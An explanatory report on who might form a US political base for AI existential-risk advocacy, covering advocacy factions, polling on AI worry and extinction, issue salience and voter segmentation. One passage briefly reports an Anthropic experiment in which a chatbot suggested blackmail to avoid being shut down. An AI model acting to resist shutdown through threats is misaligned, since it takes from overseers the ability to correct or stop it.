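# Who would support a US political movement on AI existential risk: voters, institutions and realistic levels of support

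## What is a mass political base, and why do advocates want one for AI risk?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A political base is the group of people who already agree with a cause, care strongly about it and will act for it by voting, giving money, joining a local chapter or calling their representative's office. Some Americans who worry about this risk now want such a base. They reason that politicians rarely act for a cause without voters behind it, and for most of its history this cause has had scientists, donors and think-tank staff but very few voters.

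The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. No one yet has a reliable way to make sure such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste's report for the public radio network NPR, describes it as the question of how people would keep something smarter than themselves on their side. Those who take the danger seriously say precautions have to come first because a superintelligent system would respond too quickly and skilfully for people to beat it, according to a summary by AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of this view.

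Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2022 survey that Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* cites, nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, reported that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. (The two findings can both be true. A one-in-ten chance at some unstated date is a long way from imminent danger, though it is also a long way from nothing.)

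### The terms campaigners use

It is easier for a group to claim a political base than to prove it has one. Humans First, an advocacy group, says it represents the MAGA base, Donald Trump's most committed supporters. A source familiar with the administration replied, in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. Both could be right, since a group can have support among voters without having influence in the White House.

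Persuadable voters are those outside the base who could still change their view of the issue, or their vote because of it. Hank Green, a YouTube science presenter who made a paid post with an AI safety group, described a similar position in a statement to reporters. He said he takes the competing views seriously and leans toward thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly, but does not know.

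Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Anton Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, uses cryptocurrency as his example of low salience because hardly anyone who owns no crypto cares much about it, so a political coalition loses little by letting its crypto donors have the policy they want. An issue voter is someone who would change their vote over one issue. For example, a lifelong Republican is an issue voter if she votes for a Democrat because the Republican candidate welcomed a data centre next to her town, but not if she dislikes the data centre just as much and still votes Republican.

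A frame is the aspect of a problem that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a crude example of a frame's effect. He had made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped, so Spartz found a grimmer detail in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. The same video then drew 10 million views.

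A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. It may not give money to those candidates, and it must report its donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. It also may not coordinate its spending with a candidate or party, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*. One example is Leading the Future, a network funded by investors and executives in the AI industry.

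Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Congress came close to preempting state AI laws in 2025 with a moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump sought the same result without a statute by issuing an executive order. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describe the order as directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them.

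### From experts to the public

For years, people worried about superintelligence made their case to other experts. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes how the cause attracted funding. In a 2012 post, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sharply criticized the small institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates, worked on the problem. By 2019, leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also changed its position and has granted $336 million for alignment research, according to AlgorithmWatch. Together, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and the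 people they trained found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

This "inside game" got results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency rules for AI developers; the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models; and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Officials had adopted these policies quietly and few voters knew about them, so other officials could withdraw them without attracting much notice.

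The first large appeals to a wider audience came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most advanced systems for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign it, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). Yudkowsky went much further than the letter, writing in *TIME* that the danger might require destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

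Two months later, some of the industry's leaders did sign a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the statement, which held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers, all executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. The statement made headlines, but it contained no request to the public and committed the signers to no specific action, which probably helps explain why people who were building the technology could agree to it.

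Activists founded PauseAI in the same year, and it did ask ordinary people to join, protest and press politicians for a halt. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions. Its protests stayed small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said this was because the people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, targeting the laboratories rather than any government.

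In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that a superhuman AI would wipe out humanity and that there was little time to prevent it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. Soares said he had already worked on the problem for about ten years.

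Advocates then turned to mass media in 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, had reached few people on its own. The videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew a combined total of just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. A fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of their output in that time covered AI's effects on society, from catastrophe to nearer concerns such as automation at work. Not every sponsored video mentions extinction, so the view counts overstate how many people have heard that argument.

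By autumn the warnings were reaching people who had not looked for them. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report, opens with a mother who stopped on the pavement after the school run when she read on her phone that AI insiders were claiming the technology could cause human extinction. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with ads planned for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. It drew criticism from its own side. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the campaign's video never defines superintelligence or connects it to extinction, so it persuades viewers only that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

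### Why influence with experts seemed insufficient

Advocates changed strategy partly because of the reversals in Washington and Brussels and partly because of money. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and the stated aim of supporting candidates who favour its "pro-AI agenda" and opposing those who do not. AI safety donors have funded super PACs of their own, but the side that has more money or spends it better wins that kind of contest.

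Leicht's account of salience suggests how voters might weaken the influence of donors, who get their way most easily on questions that few other people care about. Once an issue matters to many voters, a politician who does what a donor wants has to fight or bargain with groups that have more political weight. On this reasoning, public concern about AI reduces the influence that the industry's money can buy, even if the public has no detailed policy in mind. The argument depends on people caring enough to vote or organise, and agreeing with a pollster's question doesn't show that they do. Leicht himself opposes building a mass movement for AI safety because he expects cruder causes to capture it.

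Advocates of a movement also draw lessons from other campaigns. De Simone, who came from environmental work, thinks the climate movement shows that campaigners should not let an industry control the story about its own product. He also thinks some AI safety people still trust certain companies too much. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, concluded that most advocacy on AI had been expert-driven, slow and cut off from public energy. They thought movements could add the missing pressure on companies and policymakers.

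### The six factions

Anyone trying to build this base joins several other groups already active in AI politics. *The AI Factions* (2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide by the institute's executive director, Kate Gage, identifies six factions in the US, only one of which puts extinction first.

The AI safety faction holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It wants binding rules on the leading laboratories now, and it wants both parties to take up the issue. Much of its political money comes from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a nonprofit called Public First Action. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage describes a split between purists around Yudkowsky and MIRI, who want to shut development down, and a camp around Anthropic and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Some in the faction consider Anthropic hypocritical, while others consider it the best hope available.

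The AI ethics faction consists of researchers and advocates who work on harms caused by existing systems, especially bias and discrimination. Many of them consider talk of extinction a distraction. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, a group of these researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks instead of present ones. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the exchange as exposing a wider tension between the two communities. The ethics faction influences policy but spends nothing on elections.

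The AI populists care mainly about who controls the technology. According to Gage, they think most people are open to AI itself but object to the concentration of wealth and power that has come with it. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real harms and as a way to recruit people to larger demands about that concentration. Their main tactic is campaigning for moratoriums on new data centres, although some of them think this is the wrong fight. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund them. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, argues from the left that the public is already repelled by the industry and that progressives have failed to offer a story and an agenda that match this feeling. She also complains that AI safety groups save their harshest criticism for people like her. Extinction is a small part of the populists' case, which would hold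 even if the risk were zero.

MAGA populists, on the right, share some of the same targets. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their fears as the displacement of American workers, vast power held by a small and unaccountable elite, and damage to families, children and local communities. They favour limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data centre construction, and they usually use AI "safety" to mean the safety of children. They disagree with Trump's AI policy. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser at the time, represented technology companies whose interests conflict with those of the base.

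The tech right, Sacks's own side, wants AI built fast. It expects AI to bring abundance, argues that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and wants one federal law to preempt state laws. It sees "safety" as a cover for companies that want rules written to suit themselves, and Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. But the camps are not clearly separated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, while OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, signed the extinction statement.

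Gage's remaining faction, the pragmatists, works on the text of bills and stays out of campaigns. Its members have considerable influence on what a law contains but hardly help to recruit a mass base.

Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* instead uses three camps (accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics), a scheme it credits to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Three camps are enough for a debate about what AI is and how to govern it, but Gage's version is more useful for finding voters because it separates out the two populist factions, the ones with a claim to speak for large numbers of ordinary people.

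Neither of them has extinction as its main concern. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute says AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing", and all four endorsed a shared declaration of priorities on keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. But The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. AI safety groups that want a mass base will therefore have to find more people who put extinction first, or win the help of people whose main concern is something else. Their prospects depend on who those people are, which institutions could recruit them, and how many it would take to influence a government.

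## How many Americans worry about AI, and how much does it affect their politics?

Most Americans say AI worries them, but hardly any name it when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem. Both findings can be true because agreement, strength of worry and salience are different things. Agreement is whether people accept a statement, or pick an answer, that a pollster offers them. Strength of worry is how much the subject troubles them. Salience is how much it matters to them compared with other issues, such as prices and health care. If a retired teacher agreed that AI is developing too fast, a poll would count her among the people who want it slowed down, even if she felt only a little uneasy about it and voted entirely on the cost of her prescriptions.

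### Agreement about speed and superintelligence

Pollsters get their most consistent answers when they ask how fast AI is developing. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In that poll, 64 percent said AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent thought the pace was "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

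Pew Research Center had asked nearly the same question in February, but with a "not sure" option. In its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent about right, 2 percent too slowly and 16 percent not sure. The share who said "too quickly" was almost the same as AP-NORC's, so the unsure seem to come from people who would otherwise have said that the pace was fine or too slow. However, the two polls were seven months apart, and opinion may have moved in between. YouGov (2026) got 71 percent for "too fast" in early May. A range of 63 to 71 percent is narrow for three pollsters who worded their questions separately.

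Americans also broadly support safety rules for AI, but far fewer want to stop its development. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 86 percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Quinnipiac also gave people four statements about what American AI companies should do. Slowing down got 47 percent, and stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety got 30 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found earlier that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. For a group like PauseAI, which asks for a halt, the 30 percent is a better guide to support than the 64 percent.

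At the end of September, the public affairs and communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters directly about superintelligence, which it described to them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of these voters, 58 percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Mousicos names no outside client, so the firm seems to have paid for the survey itself. That is less concerning than funding from an AI safety group, but a firm that sells communications advice also benefits from a finding that gets it into the news just before an election.

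The 58 percent is nearly double the share who chose a halt in Quinnipiac's poll. Perhaps people find it easier to oppose a machine that does not exist yet than to support halting work on "powerful AI systems", a phrase that might cover products they already use.

All these numbers share the weakness that people can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. It found that 69.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, while 51.7 percent at least somewhat agreed that it would have valuable unintended outcomes. The two shares add up to 121 percent, so at least 21 percent of people must have agreed with both.

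Those people's answers were consistent, since a technology can be both harmful and valuable. But a safety group could accurately publish only the figure on harm, and an AI company only the figure on value, from the same survey. The difference is clearer among those who felt strongly: 20.1 percent strongly agreed about the harm and only 6.2 percent about the value.

### How strong the worry is

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally.

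Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared this with four other surveys for the research site Our World in Data. In all five, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. Opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent.

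The size of the gap depended on the answers available. In March, Quinnipiac asked people whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives, with no middle option, and 55 percent said harm while 34 percent said good. The negative share is about the same as in Pew's result, but the positive share is almost four times as large. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects. Still, it suggests that many of the people who aren't worried about AI are ambivalent, and choose a positive answer only when there is no middle option. They seem unlikely to turn out to defend the industry.

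Far fewer Americans feel strongly about AI than worry about it. In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, which Roser includes, 17 percent called AI's effect on society "extremely bad" and 2 percent called it "extremely good". An estimate of how many Americans are intensely opposed to AI should start nearer to 17 percent than to 52, and even some of those people may never act on their opposition.

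Many people also think AI mainly endangers others. Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent personally. The share choosing one of the two highest answers on a five-point scale fell from 48.6 percent for society to 34.7 percent for the average American and 24.1 percent for themselves. This is a problem for a movement if people are more willing to act on a threat to their own household. Even so, in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively.

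### Who thinks AI could end humanity

Quinnipiac asked in its September poll, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38 percent said they were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. AI safety groups are most likely to quote the combined 73 percent who were very or somewhat concerned.

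Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair, but the risk they have in mind may be small. The wording is hedged with "could" and "potentially", so someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can honestly say she is somewhat concerned.

The magazine *The Argument* asked a stricter question. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, it polled 3,008 registered voters on how likely it was that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 27 percent called it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

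Question wording probably explains much of the 46-point gap between the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned and the 27 percent who told *The Argument* that extinction was likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent could be somewhat or very concerned and still call extinction unlikely, so she would be counted in the first figure but not the second. Some of the gap may also come from other differences between the polls, since one covered all adults and the other registered voters, and Quinnipiac did its interviews after a run of news about rogue AI agents.

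Other wordings give results in between. When YouGov asked in March 2026 how concerned people were that a technology "will" cause the end of the human race, 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned, with only 14 percent very concerned. "A technology" might bring to mind nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the question doesn't cleanly measure concern about either. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that a majority agreed with a statement using "could", and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll with a similar result. "Terrified" is Landymore's word, and it is stronger than these polls can support, because people can accept that something could happen without worrying much about it.

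### Extinction next to jobs, children and relationships

Extinction ranks low when people can compare it with other worries. In YouGov's March survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about personal privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance. All four figures are far above the 41 percent who were concerned about the end of the human race.

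Worry about jobs is harder to rank, since pollsters tend to ask how people expect AI to affect jobs, not how much they mind. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 percent of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. The closest figures on relationships come from the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public attitudes to AI. In its survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, the replacement of human relationships ranked first among worries about AI and job loss second, but that ranking is not for the United States alone.

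People who fear an AI catastrophe may not be thinking of the one AI safety groups describe. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. So at least some of the 73 percent who worry about human survival must be thinking mainly of what terrorists, governments or companies might do with AI. They might support controls on who can use a dangerous model without caring much about the alignment problem.

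The ranking changes when the question is about control instead of extinction. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said so of protecting American workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, so this result is better for AI safety groups than the extinction figures. But people readily endorse this kind of goal in polls, and nobody was likely to tell an interviewer that AI should escape human control.

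### Whether worry is growing

When Pew first asked Americans about their concern and excitement over AI in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. (The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but Pew treats the results as a single trend.) Most of the change came before June 2025. The concerned share was 50 percent that month and 52 percent a year later, a difference that could be sampling error.

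Some specific fears have grown much faster. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. In a mid-October Pew survey of 5,273 adults, more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and the share who expect it to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years rose sharply (Park, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar trend for September.

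Not every measure of worry about AI rose during 2026. The share of people who saw harm from AI in daily life was 55 percent in Quinnipiac's March poll and 53 percent in September, despite the summer's news about rogue agents. The clearest increases were in worry about jobs, schools and the environment, so they don't show whether fear of extinction is rising.

Two figures from the Seismic Foundation seem to conflict on that point. In its 2025 paper, concern about loss of control held steady near 60 percent, but in 2026 campaigners cited Seismic as finding that this concern had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The fall comes from the five-country survey, so it can't show that Americans stopped worrying. A drop that steep also more likely reflects a change in the question, or in how the answers were counted, than a change in opinion.

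Quinnipiac's September result shows how easily this could happen. In that poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned about human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned. Comparing the combined figure from one year with the "very concerned" figure from another would make concern appear to have nearly halved. Something like this may explain Seismic's figures, though that is a guess. No US poll with constant wording shows such a collapse, and neither Seismic figure is a safe basis for claims about American opinion.

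### Salience against other issues

Gallup (2026) measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, which is a much harder test than any question that mentions AI. In July, less than half a percent gave an answer in the closest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", after a high of 1 percent in April (Gallup, 2026). By comparison, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, between 28 and 38 percent named an economic problem in each month from July to September.

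AI may still have political weight despite this result. Someone who fears losing her job to a chatbot may answer "jobs", which Gallup would presumably count as an economic problem. Guns also stood below half a percent in July, and few politicians would conclude that guns never decide a vote. An issue can matter a great deal to a small group, or matter only when a candidate's position on it offends people, even if nobody mentions it first to a pollster. Gun owners and gun control campaigners, however, have organisations to remind politicians that guns can affect votes.

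By Jain's figures, only about 2 percent of registered voters both think AI is likely to cause human extinction and rank it among their top two issues. That is about 60 of the 3,008 people in *The Argument*'s poll. In total, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, including 25 percent who left AI out of their top two issues. Because those figures are rounded, the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent. Only 6 percent of voters put AI in their top two, and about 4 percent did so without expecting extinction.

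Jain's title goes too far in saying that the 25 percent "don't care". Respondents could choose only two issues, so a voter can care about AI and still choose prices and health care. Voters may also believe that extinction is decades away, or that nobody they could vote for would prevent it. A candidate who offers a remedy might win over voters who see none, but would first have to persuade those who think the danger is remote that it is close.

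AI still ranked behind the usual issues just before the midterm elections. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's October polling. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. It also cited a separate poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A data centre has a specific location and a planning hearing, so opponents know where to object and whom to blame, and they don't need a view on superintelligence to oppose one.

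Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, by 76 percent to 54. But when adults were asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters who put AI first therefore have no obvious party to support, and candidates from either party could still try to win them over.

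## Which voters are most likely to form the base?

Almost every group of Americans worries about AI, but the people most worried about jobs are not always the people most worried about extinction. A 40-year-old paralegal who expects AI to take over her work and a 22-year-old student who expects it to cause human extinction might both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. The student already agrees with a campaign about existential risk, but the campaign would have to persuade the paralegal that the risk is real or settle for an alliance with her.

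### Who worries about jobs and daily life

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, is one of the most detailed recent breakdowns by group. The center interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, most of whom had also answered in February and March. The table shows the percentage of each group who expect AI to affect the US badly over the next ten years, who expect it to affect jobs badly, and who worry about losing their own job or hours. The figures on worry about losing one's own job or hours come from the spring.

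| Group | Bad for the US | Bad for jobs | Worried about own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39 | 58 | 29 |
| Democrats | 41 | 66 | 35 |
| Republicans | 36 | 50 | 21 |
| Aged 18–29 | 47 | 69 | 29 |
| Aged 30–49 | 42 | 57 | 44 |
| Aged 65 and over | 30 | 50 | 8 |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54 | 58 | 26 |
| Heavy users of AI | 29 | 57 | 31 |

Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans on all three questions, though half of Republicans expect AI to harm employment. The partisan gap seems to be new. In June 2025, Pew found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and in earlier years Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of Pew's text.

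Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about the country and about jobs in general. People aged 30 to 49 are the likeliest to fear for their own job, perhaps because more of them have a career to lose. (The figure for over-65s is low mainly because 73 percent of them were not working.)

Non-users of AI were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect it to harm the country, but the two groups gave nearly the same answer about jobs. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Young adults don't fit this pattern well. They are the most negative age group, even though Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey found that 61 percent of under-30s used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of over-65s.

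Women view AI more negatively than men. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). In that poll, AI's net favourability, the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one, was minus 41 among women under 50 and minus 44 among all voters aged 18 to 34, but plus 2 among men over 50 (The Greek Courier, 2026).

Views of AI also differ by income and education. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56 percent of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried about AI displacing jobs, compared with 47 percent of those who earned more. In a Fox News poll, voters with a college degree were at least 10 points more likely than those without one to call AI a good thing, whether for society, their daily life or their career.

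Parenthood alone is a poor guide to who would support the movement. In the same Fox News poll, parents were more positive about AI than people without children. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 how fast the country should develop AI, mothers were more likely than fathers to favor a slower pace (Balara, 2025). A group that wants to recruit parents should probably start with mothers.

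Breakdowns by religion are rare. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 73 percent of adults want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. That figure covers the whole public, so it cannot show whether churchgoers worry more about AI than other adults.

Poll results for older people are mixed. In Tech Newsday's figures, 79 percent of over-65s thought AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group, but in Annenberg's survey they were the least likely to expect harm. Balara also found that under-30s were more likely than over-65s to want a slower pace, though the December question offered rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China" as the alternative, which may have appealed more to older voters. A campaign for a slowdown will find different supporters depending on how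 it words the question.

### Who worries about extinction

Liberals have become much more concerned that AI will end humanity, and conservatives have not. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The party gap was smaller when YouGov asked in March about "a technology" ending the human race, with 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned, according to *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

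AI safety groups have gained potential supporters, but mostly on one side of politics. The 44 percent of conservatives are still a large group, but it has not grown in three years.

Young adults also worry more about extinction, at least according to older polling. In 2023, YouGov found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those over 65.

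Knowing more about AI does not seem to reduce this fear. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey in which 36 percent of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Those people rated their own knowledge, and some may have learned about AI from warnings about its dangers. In YouGov's March survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as worried about extinction as everyone else.

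Liberals, young people and those who consider themselves well informed about AI are the most worried about extinction. Worry about jobs is strongest among people in mid-career and those on lower incomes. Young Democrats are probably in both groups, but the findings come from separate polls, which can't show how much the groups overlap.

### How the Seismic study sorted people

Segmentation uses survey data to group people by shared attitudes, whereas a breakdown by age or sex groups people who may disagree about nearly everything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a segmentation that the Seismic Foundation based on its June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

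Seismic showed each person fifteen pairs of opposed statements and asked them to place themselves on a scale between the two. An invented example would be a scale from "AI will make my work easier" to "AI will make me replaceable." The analysts rescaled the answers so that every question had the same average and the same spread. Otherwise, questions with widely scattered answers would have counted more than the rest.

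Seismic then used principal component analysis, which combines overlapping questions into independent scores, called axes. If people who fear for the economy nearly always fear for their jobs too, those two questions measure almost the same attitude, and counting both would give it double weight. The first axis captures as much of the variation between people as possible, the second captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on. Seismic's first three axes captured 49 percent of the variation.

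After this step each respondent is a point in space, and people with similar attitudes lie close together. A Gaussian mixture model treats the points as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, size and shape. The algorithm starts with rough clouds, calculates the probability that each person belongs to each one, adjusts the clouds to fit those probabilities, and repeats until the clouds stop changing. Seismic put each person in the group with the highest probability, so someone with a 40 percent chance of belonging to one group and a 35 percent chance of belonging to another would count only as a member of the first.

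The analysts also had to choose how many clouds to use. More clouds generally fit the data better, and with enough of them the model would describe individual quirks instead of groups. The Bayesian information criterion corrects for this by charging for complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. If the analysts kept all fifteen axes, each extra group would add 136 quantities: one for its share of the public, fifteen for its centre and 120 for its shape. With 10,000 respondents, log n is about 9.2, so an extra group would improve the score only if it lowered the first term by more than about 1,250. Seismic used this criterion to choose twenty groups.

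### The groups Seismic considers ready to act

Seismic Foundation's *On the razor's edge* picks out five of the twenty groups: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Their members worried more than average about some aspect of AI or thought their own jobs were exposed to it, and they were also more likely to take civic action.

The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As briefly describes all five groups, but its summary looks machine-written, so the descriptions need some caution. It describes the Anxious Alarmists as people who see AI as one more symptom of decline, the Diverse Dreamers as hopeful but protective of children's safety and of identity, and the Stressed Strivers as overwhelmed by daily life and vulnerable to job loss. It also calls the Alarmists "disengaged" while describing every group as more politically active than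 average, which is hard to reconcile.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour two of the five groups, the Tech-Positive Urbanites and the Guardians, whom they rename World Guardians. Among other reasons, they cite these groups' high turnout, readiness for civic action and awareness of AI.

The Tech-Positive Urbanites are well educated, use AI eagerly and join protests much more often than the average citizen. Most have mid-level white-collar jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to agree that AI could soon do almost everything in their current job, so they worry mostly about work and money.

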